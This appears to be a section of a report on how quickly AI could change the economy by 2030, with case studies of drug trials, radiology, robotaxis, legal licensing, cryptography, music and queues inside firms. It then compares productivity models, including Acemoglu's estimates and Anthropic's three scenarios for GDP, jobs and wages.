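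Rapid improvement helps and hinders adoption. A factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy one, while a company that rents a model often gets a better one within months at little extra cost. But new models also disrupt the process of building trust. Suppose an insurer will let AI settle claims alone once it is 95 percent confident that serious mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If *p* is the highest acceptable error rate, the number of checked cases it needs without a single mistake is roughly

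*n* = 3 / *p*

or 3,000 claims. An insurer with 5,000 claims a week could finish the test in a few days. One with 50 a week would need 60 weeks, and by then its supplier would probably have replaced the model. Small firms could rely on larger firms' results, if their claims are similar and someone publishes the results. For rare and dangerous decisions, where the acceptable rate might be one in a million, testing takes 3 million cases, however clever the AI is.

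People must also give AI access and authority. A hospital has to open its records, and a bank has to let an AI agent move money. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Air traffic control has no competitors, so it lacks the pressure that might make a retailer hand over authority quickly.

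### What the historical record can establish

Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so the sample leaves out failures and probably some technologies that are still spreading slowly. More importantly, people did the adapting in every case. The record is good evidence that organisations take years to change when managers and engineers have to work out the changes themselves. But none of these technologies could do a large part of that work, so the record can't show how much faster organisations would change with one that could.

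For AI to start a productivity boom by the end of 2030, the boom would have to come within eight years of ChatGPT's launch, nearly three times as fast as with personal computers and five times as fast as with electricity. That speed-up is plausible, since AI needs no new factories and can do some of its own installation. But the computer boom added only about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, and the electrical boom of the 1920s did not bring sustained growth of 10 percent either. Repeating either boom faster would still fall far short of transformative change. Transformation by 2030 would require AI's effects to be much larger as well as faster, and these precedents give no reason to expect larger effects.

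## Fields where change came quickly and fields where it waited

How long a new technology takes to have an effect varies between fields, and averages from the history of electricity and computers don't show this variation. In some fields, AI's work takes effect as soon as somebody uses it, while in others it first needs a clinical trial or a licensing body's approval. The table lists one thing AI could do in each of six fields and how long the next step took.

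| Field | What AI could do, and since when | Next step | Time that step took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Help design a drug for lung scarring, mid-2021 | Trials and approval | Over 9 years, if all goes well |
| Radiology | Match radiologists on one diagnosis, 2017 | Reading most scans without a radiologist | Not reached after 9 years |
| Driverless cars | Drive a passenger alone on public roads, 2015 | Paid rides open to the public | 5 years |
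| Law | Pass the American bar exam, 2023 | Licence for a law firm built on AI | About 2 years |
| Cryptography | Find weaknesses in encryption now in use, 2026 | AI companies bring forward their own repairs | Months at most |
| Music | Generate whole songs for the public, late 2023 | Half of one streaming service's new tracks | About 2½ years |

The steps differ too much in size for the last column to rank the fields. For example, a licence for one small law firm changes far less than a very large amount of new music.

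### Drug development

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company picked the protein at the end of 2019. Finding a candidate drug took 18 months, and the first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the search began, according to the medical news outlet AJMC.

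From there, AI made much less difference. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as telling reporters, "After that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company started mid-stage trials in China and the United States in parallel, GEN reported. One trial gave 54 patients the drug and 17 a placebo for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients on 60 milligrams once a day. The result is promising, but only 18 patients took that dose, too few to establish that the drug works.

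In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in Phase 3, the large final trial before approval. That was more than four years after the first safety tests, even though patients in the mid-stage trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. According to Proffitt, the company plans to divide the next four years as follows.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | 26 |
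| Treating the last recruit for a year | 12 |
| Analysing the results | 1 |
| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Regulator's review | 6 |

The review takes only an eighth of this time. Recruitment takes the longest, because about 50 hospitals must find patients with a fairly rare disease, and each will enrol roughly one every four months. Doubling the number of hospitals might halve the 26 months of recruitment, if the company could pay for them and they could find the patients. The year of treatment is harder to shorten, because the disease progresses slowly and a shorter trial would provide less evidence of whether the drug slows it.

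If AI had found the candidate instantly, the same schedule would end in March 2029 instead of September 2030. A drug that AI designs in 2027 would reach patients around 2036 if it moved at rentosertib's pace. Almost all the new medicines that doctors prescribe in 2030 will therefore come from candidates already in trials, many of which will fail.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later, Stanford researchers published a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the four radiologists they compared it with. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI programs for radiology. But Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic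 radiology that same year, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average.

Regulatory clearance lets a company sell a program, usually as an aid to a doctor. Most programs look for one or a few problems on one type of scan, and many do worse at hospitals whose machines or patients differ from those in the training data. In most places a radiologist still signs the report and answers for mistakes, and insurers pay for a doctor's reading. Even in the Swedish mammography trial, at least one radiologist read every image.

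The law is only part of the explanation. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, obtained European approval for software that reports on healthy-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist, but European hospitals still employ people to read scans. One reason is that reading scans is a smaller part of the job than outsiders assume. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

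If AI halves the reading time, radiologists need 18 percent less time per scan overall, so the same staff can handle 22 percent more scans. If demand for scans grows by 4 percent a year, it absorbs that extra capacity in five years and no one loses a job. A general model that could read any scan and write a dependable report would change this calculation, but the first nine years are a reason not to infer job losses from a model's test score.

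### Driverless cars

Google's self-driving car project, now a separate company called Waymo, drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, in October 2015 with nobody else in the car. It opened a paid driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix five years later. In August 2023, California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

Expansion has since become much faster. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleets are still small. Bloomberg estimates more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only around 50 each in Orlando and Houston (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars.

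Getting permission now seems to take Waymo less time than it used to. California's regulator approved its expansion into San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August. In San Diego, the first members of the public got rides at the start of September, and anyone could hail one by October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Two weeks later, the company announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

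Waymo's ridership is growing more slowly than its service area. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the regulator's data and finds about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up 50 percent in a year but only 8 percent above April's peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides fell to about 288,000 a week over July and August. In the third quarter, its cars drove nearly 48 percent of their miles without a passenger. Collisions fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove 18 percent further.

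Cost also slows change. Waymo is part of a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to a Fortune article by Hong (2026), *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division has other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

Waymo has to buy more cars to serve many more customers, whereas a software company can add a million from the same data centre, at least for a while. If Waymo's California fleet has about 2,100 cars, each gives around 24 rides a day. If California's 39 million residents each make two trips a day, carrying a tenth of those trips at that rate would take about 325,000 cars, roughly 90 times as many as in the ten fleets combined. If rides keep growing by 50 percent a year, Waymo will provide about 1.8 million a week in California by autumn 2030, or roughly 0.3 percent of trips.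 Driverless taxis could be a familiar sight in most large American cities by then, but people would still do nearly all of the driving.

### Who may sign a legal document

Legal work consists mostly of text, which suits language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in March 2023. A law firm can use a model immediately, without buying a vehicle or running a clinical trial. The restrictions apply when the work leaves the firm.

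In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing, unless the parties represent themselves. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, while OpenAI paid nothing. As long as the signer bears the risk, a careful lawyer will check every citation, and checking may take longer than drafting.

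Most American states also forbid people without a law licence from giving legal advice on a particular case, and most forbid non-lawyers from owning law firms. An AI company therefore can't simply open a cheap online law firm for the whole country. In early 2023, the start-up DoNotPay planned to use AI to give a defendant arguments through an earpiece in traffic court. It dropped the plan after its chief executive said state bar officials had threatened prosecution.

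England took a more permissive route. In May 2025 its regulator of solicitors authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Clients must approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces. How far such a firm can grow depends on how much its solicitors have to check, so the regulator's decision on checking could affect the price of legal help more than the next improvement in the model. A solicitor who spends 15 minutes checking every claim can handle 32 in an eight-hour day, or 320 if the regulator accepts a check of one claim in ten.

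Hourly billing weakens lawyers' incentive to work faster. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, lawyers who bill by the hour should charge only for the time they spend. At $400 an hour, a lawyer who uses AI to finish a five-hour contract in one hour loses $1,600 in fees unless more work comes in or the firm moves to fixed fees.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Websites and banks protect data with methods that rely on mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster solution, these systems immediately become less secure, even if their owners don't know about it. The discovery doesn't need a licence or clinical trial to have this effect.

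In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. A more serious announcement came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

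The companies have not named the affected methods, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the main public-key methods in use, is affected (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed around different problems to withstand quantum computers. The two AI companies had planned to finish their own move several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

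The US National Security Agency had called for faster migration three days earlier, and eight large technology companies endorsed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). For most organisations, though, only the plans have changed quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, explains that they must first find out where they use the old methods and decide what to do about equipment that can't be updated. An executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

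Slow replacement is dangerous because adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for this. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how many years the data must stay secret, *y* is how many years the replacement takes and *z* is how many years remain until someone can break the old method. If a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption and its records must stay private for ten, a practical attack at any time in the next 14 years would expose some of them.

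A few days earlier, Anthropic had also weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards. It did not break them in practice, but it is now slightly less confident in them for the long run. Organisations may therefore have to replace their encryption more than once. Repairing the damage takes years, even though assessing it takes only months. Cryptography is the clearest case here of AI changing the outside world within months, although AI made an old protection less reliable rather than providing a new service.

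### Music

Anyone can make a song with AI and upload it through a distributor for a few dollars. Generators that produce whole songs became widely available in late 2023. In July 2026, AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, for the first time (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer*). Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

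AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, usually because someone had automated the listening to collect royalties. If the fraudulent share is still that high, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

This is an imperfect measure of demand. Deezer labels the AI tracks it detects and keeps them out of recommendations, so listeners rarely come across them by accident. Comparing new uploads with all listening is also slightly biased against AI music, because much of what people play is years old and most new songs by people attract hardly any listeners either. In a 2025 blind test, 97 percent of those surveyed couldn't tell AI music from human music, so poor sound can't be the only reason AI music gets so few listeners.

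Newer figures suggest that AI music spreads further on services that do less to limit it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. One track is a low threshold, but most users believe they have none. In the same survey, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out AI music, and Deezer has promised to add this option by the end of the year.

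People don't need a professional license to make music, so the supply of songs could grow about as fast as people chose to upload them. But people have limited time to listen, and many care who made a song. The same limits would apply to AI-written novels or films, however cheap they become.

### One request inside a firm

Most office work has no outside regulator, but firms have many rules of their own. Suppose a stock manager at a supermarket chain asks for a weekly forecast of which products will run out. An analyst has to agree with the manager on what to predict, get permission to use suppliers' data, write the program and have others approve it. The figures below are invented but typical.

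| Step | Hours of work | Working days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting to agree on the forecast | 1 | 4 |
| Permission to use the data | 1 | 8 |
| Writing and testing the program | 16 | 0 |
| Review by a colleague | 2 | 1 |
| Security check and release | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

At eight working hours a day, the manager waits almost 21 days. If AI cuts the programming from 16 hours to 1, the firm saves 68 percent of the labour, but the manager gets the forecast only 9 percent sooner.

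AI can even make the wait longer. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait is

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average time a review takes and *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With two-hour reviews and a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time, programmers wait 8 hours. If AI helps them submit 19 percent more code, the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time and the wait grows to 38 hours, nearly five working days. The stock manager would then get the forecast about two days later than before the firm had AI.

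The formula also shows that if AI halves the time each review takes, the reviewer will be busy only 47.5 percent of the time and the average wait will drop from 38 hours to less than one. Firms that speed up their most crowded step may therefore see sudden improvements after years of disappointing results.

The eight-day wait for permission is a different problem. Whoever controls the suppliers' data gains little from a better stock forecast and may be blamed for a leak, so delaying is safer for them. A firm could decide once which data an AI agent may use and for which purposes, instead of ruling on each request. But a manager has to take responsibility for that decision, and the agent's programming skill doesn't make that decision much easier.

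### The legal calendar to 2030

Several new AI laws take effect before 2030. The European Union has postponed the strictest duties in its AI Act, the high-risk rules. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were due in August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved both sets to the dates below.

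| Date | Law | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California, SB 53 | Large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report |
| January 2027 | Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| December 2027 | EU AI Act, sensitive uses | Risk controls, records and human oversight |
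| August 2028 | EU AI Act, regulated products | The same duties for AI in those products |

The three state laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and impose no new duties on the hospitals or banks that use them. The laws are also unlikely to slow development much, because a small staff can publish a safety plan and report accidents. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

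The European rules affect use more directly. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to document how it works, test it and make sure a person can overrule it. This may take a small supplier months. However, the rules don't forbid the software, and most everyday uses, such as drafting letters or writing code, aren't high-risk. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their makers change them significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

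Before 2030, older laws will probably delay the use of AI more than laws written specifically for it. Drug regulation, court rules and professional licensing already apply to AI, regardless of when the new laws take effect.

### Whether competition or politics will remove the delays

People who expect rapid change often reply that these delays will end once the gains are obvious, because firms that wait will lose customers and governments that wait will fall behind their rivals. Some recent events support them. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months before they had applied to anyone, and the American government cut five years from its own encryption deadline.

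The best example of a fast trial is an older one, the final trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, which began in late July 2020 and led to American emergency authorisation by mid-December. Governments paid for doses in advance, regulators reviewed results as they came in, and the trial enrolled more than 40,000 people within months. Trials can clearly recruit faster than 320 patients in 26 months. But infections were so common that the vaccine trial could count enough of them in weeks. Lung scarring takes longer to measure, even when a government wants a quick answer.

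Political pressure can also add delays. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another car. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. In the Deezer survey, 69 percent of respondents thought fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. If many voters start losing their jobs to AI, politicians may find it easier to add a signature requirement than to remove one.

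Competition speeds change most where rivals can legally skip the slow step and customers can switch easily. A software start-up can release code without committee approval, and a shop can replace its forecasting supplier. But a new drug company faces the same trial rules as an old one, and a new law firm needs the same signatures from licensed lawyers. Competition between countries might loosen those rules, but only if one country first accepts the risk and others see that it turned out well.

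Removing the need for permission would leave other limits in place. If the regulator approved rentosertib on the day it received the application, the drug would arrive in March 2030, six months sooner. Waymo already has permission to operate across much of urban California but lacks the cars to carry more than a tiny share of the traffic. By 2030, pressure could plausibly reduce many waits for approval from years to months, and competition could do the same for queues inside firms. Both will do much less to speed up trials that have to follow patients for a year or services that require building and paying for many machines.

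## Economic models of output and jobs in 2030

Delays differ so much between fields that nobody can add them up one field at a time. Economists who want a figure for the whole country instead treat the economy as a list of tasks, then estimate how many of them AI will do and how much cheaper it will make them. Their estimates range from almost no extra growth to growth of more than 20 percent a year. Much of the disagreement comes from a few inputs.

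### A formula with four inputs

The simplest model only needs multiplication. Suppose an economy spends 2 percent of its resources on reviewing contracts, and AI makes that work 25 percent cheaper. This frees 0.5 percent of the economy's resources, so the same workers and machines can produce about 0.5 percent more. In general,

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

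Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses it to estimate AI's effect over ten years. The paper calculates the share of tasks affected as the share exposed to AI times the fraction of those on which AI is worth its price. It calculates the cost saving as the saving on labour times labour's share of the cost. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the formula from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper with different inputs and gets an answer ten times as large. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (MIT Stone Center) compares the two papers.

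| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The first two inputs account for most of the gap. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that looked at the abilities each job requires and found about 60 percent of US jobs exposed. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, which found that AI was worth its price on 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel expect this share to reach 50 percent within ten years, because computing costs have been falling by 22 percent a year. Their higher estimate of labour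 savings includes the early trial in which programmers wrote a basic web server, which Acemoglu leaves out as too narrow.

Evidence from 2026 favours Aghion and Bunel on the first two inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 people were already making significant use of Claude for tasks that fill about 14 percent of American working time, even counting assistance at half weight. That figure covers only one company's product and predates the strongest models, so 20 percent looks too low for the mid-2030s. Prices have also fallen faster than either paper assumed, judging by what Ramp's customers pay for tokens.

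The saving on labour is much less certain. Alibaba's assistant shortened customer service chats by 1 to 4 percent, while programmers who use AI heavily may save a third to half of their time. Aghion and Bunel also treat a productivity gain as a cost saving of the same size, but a worker who gets 40 percent more done costs only 29 percent less per unit of work. If their 40 percent figure is a productivity gain, their estimate falls from 0.68 to about 0.5 percentage points a year.

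Researchers at the OECD have applied similar methods industry by industry. *Miracle or Myth?* puts the extra TFP growth at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises later work, which puts AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and Britain, and at 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan.

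None of these estimates comes close to transformative change. Even with every input set to the highest value Aghion and Bunel consider, the gain is only 1.24 percentage points a year. If their central gain of 6.8 percent arrived in four years instead of ten, it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year. But the formula is reliable only for small changes. It assumes that each task keeps its weight in the economy, which can't be right if AI makes a third of all work nearly free.

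### How much the slowest tasks hold back the rest

Suppose a restaurant's staff spend half their time cooking and half serving. Then a machine takes over the cooking at no cost, and the cooks become waiters. If each meal needs as much service as before, the restaurant can serve twice as many meals, however fast the machine is. If diners will accept larger meals with less service, the restaurant can gain more.

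Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero when every meal needs a fixed amount of service. Below 1, the slowest tasks limit output. If a share *s* of tasks becomes free and all workers move to the rest, output per worker rises by the factor

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| σ | 10% of tasks free | 30% free | 50% free |
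|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.04 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.69 | 5.95 | 32 |

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Nobody has measured this value well, and it matters a great deal because free tasks could raise output without limit if it is 1 or above.

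The full doubling of output also requires 30 percent of tasks to cost nothing, which is a demanding assumption. With σ at 0.5, making those tasks twice as productive raises output by 20 percent. Making them ten times as productive raises it by 58 percent, and a hundred times by 88 percent.

The example leaves out capital. AI needs chips and electricity, and a former accountant who becomes a builder needs tools and a site. The example also leaves out the time workers need to retrain and relocate. If output doubles in four years, the economy grows by about 20 percent a year, but if those moves stretch the doubling to twenty years, growth is under 4 percent a year. Finally, the example assumes that people want everything the economy can produce. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticizes most economic studies of AI on this point, because they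 estimate how much more the economy could supply but seldom examine what people would use it for.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues add capital and job searches to this kind of model. Their paper, published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, covers the United States up to the start of 2030. They divide each task, such as reviewing contracts, into instances, such as reviewing one contract. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers.

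Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, uses a nurse as an example. AI may chart a patient's vital signs by itself and help draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe the patient. It may also create a new task, such as checking how well another AI decides which patients to treat first.

All three scenarios begin with AI doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. This figure is the 14 percent of tasks that AI can do multiplied by the assumed 10 percent of instances in which people use it for them. The values for 2030 are also assumptions, with no probabilities attached.

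| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

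The model turns these inputs into the following results for January 2030. "Baseline" means the same economy without AI.

| Result | Baseline | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with baseline | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
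| Cognitive wages, compared with baseline | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with baseline | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches 10 percent growth, and the model's projections end too early to show whether that growth would last. Growth in the substantial scenario would still be remarkable, since the American economy's fastest annual growth during the 1990s boom was 4.7 percent, in 1999.

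In the substantial scenario, multiplying the inputs as Acemoglu does gives a TFP gain of only about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent because AI makes capital more useful, and firms respond by adding 14 percent more of it.

#### Jobs and wages

When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some workers have to look for jobs in other occupations, and the model assumes that this switch is hard. Normally, only about one in seven unemployed people who find work move between cognitive and other occupations. Switching is even harder in the substantial and extreme scenarios. Cheaper cognitive work also raises demand for other work. If architects can produce designs faster, for example, developers may want more builders, which would raise builders' pay.

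In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Pay shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. In the model, transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP could restore cognitive workers' lost income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent richer. No country has made transfers that large in response to a new technology.

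Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, cognitive workers' pay ends up 42 percent below the baseline and their unemployment rate stays at 2.6 percent. If wages hardly move, their pay ends up slightly above the baseline and 24 percent of them are unemployed. The scenario's 17.9 percent figure is therefore much less certain than it looks.

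#### How the supply of capital changes the results

The model's results depend heavily on how much more capital savers and lenders provide when returns rise. In the main version, the stock of capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use it. The table shows the results of the extreme scenario when that 3 percent figure is replaced with other values.

| Growth in capital for a 1% higher return | Extra capital by 2030 | GDP | Average wage |
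|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | +21% | −9% |
| 3% | 56% | +32% | +10% |
| 6% | 67% | +37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | 82% | +43% | +30% |

When capital is scarce, its owners collect most of the gain from AI, and the average worker ends up poorer than without it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than 3 percent. They chose that figure because investors worldwide finance AI computers and companies can build them in a year or two. The computers may be built that quickly, but some of the gas turbines that power them take much longer to arrive.

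#### What the model leaves out

The paper leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could make its scenarios too cautious. It also leaves out financial crises and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work, either of which could turn a boom into a recession. The paper was written for a company that sells AI, which is a possible source of bias, although a forecast of 18 percent unemployment among office workers and professionals is unlikely to help sell it.

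According to Anthropic, some outside economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what was already visible, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

The complaint about the modest scenario is partly justified. In that scenario, AI does 4 percent of all work in 2030 and cuts the labour needed for it by about a quarter, which saves 1 percent of working time. In mid-2026, American workers estimated that AI was already saving them 2.2 percent. If that estimate is right and savings keep growing as fast as AI's share of working hours, they will reach about 5 percent by early 2030, compared with 4.3 percent in the substantial scenario. But people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, so a result between the modest and substantial scenarios seems at least as likely.

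#### Why 2027 will not settle the question

The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, because they start from the same point and AI use then follows S-shaped curves. The paper's formulas imply the following shares of all work done with AI.

| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 7.5% | 30% |

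Ordinary GDP growth in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against a boom in 2029. Surveys of AI use could give an earlier warning, since by the start of 2028 AI would be doing more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Economists would need to measure how much work people do with AI, because the number of firms that use it could be similar in both scenarios.

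### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows an explosion in growth. Normally, a firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone gains less from each new machine. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit weakens or disappears. Moll and Imas can produce a boom by putting innocent-looking numbers into a textbook model. They object that such a boom requires five things to be true at once:

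1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Anthropic's extreme scenario has double-digit growth, so it offers a way to test how necessary the first three are.

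#### Fast automation

In the extreme scenario, AI has automated 27 percent of all work by 2030 and helps people with another 3 percent. To get there, AI's share of work would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year for three and a half years. The share of working hours in which Americans use AI has grown only 1.28-fold a year, slightly slower than the modest scenario requires. More capable agents could raise that rate, and businesses' use of tokens is already growing much faster.

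Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that AI transforms an economy only once agents can coordinate with each other well enough, so tests of single agents miss part of what matters. Imas is Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics, so this caution comes partly from inside the AI industry.

#### Spending on automated work

The second assumption is about how customers respond when something gets cheaper. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of the work it does by 55 percent. With σ at 0.5, customers buy roughly 50 percent more of that work, so they spend about a third less on it. Automated work then makes up a smaller share of the economy, and slow, expensive human work makes up a larger share.

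The model includes this effect and still reaches 15 percent growth. The elasticity formula helps explain why. If AI made all cognitive work free and every worker moved to other jobs, output per worker would rise sevenfold with σ at 0.5, and 2.7-fold even with σ at zero. At 10 percent growth a year, the sevenfold rise would take about 20 years and the 2.7-fold rise about 10. Such bottlenecks do more to limit how long a boom could last than to rule one out by 2030.

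But Moll and Imas also have in mind messy jobs that AI can only partly do, services that customers want from a person, and scarce physical inputs. The model represents these crudely. It assumes AI can't do 38 percent of work, but it omits land and raw materials, which AI can't produce more of at will.

#### Buyers and investors

Korinek and colleagues assume that someone always buys the extra output. In their extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who are richer than average and tend to save more of what they earn. Firms might therefore struggle to sell a third more goods and services, unless other firms buy them as investment.

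Investment is a bigger problem. Capital in the model starts at about 3.5 years of output. Without AI, GDP in 2030 would be about $33.6 trillion at 2025 prices, so 56 percent more capital means roughly $66 trillion of extra buildings, machines and computers. Firms would have to add about $19 trillion a year from mid-2026, or around half of GDP. The substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion a year. The data-centre investment that the Federal Reserve review projects for the end of 2027 is less than a fifth of that $4.6 trillion.

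These sums are rough, because the model treats all capital as one kind of good. Falling computer prices could reduce the cost considerably, and foreign investors could pay for part of it. Still, even the version with scarce capital requires an extra $39 trillion. Growth of 15 percent depends on so much construction that it would probably come later than 2030, even if the model's assumptions about AI are right. The substantial scenario's GDP figure for 2030 looks too high for the same reason, though by much less.

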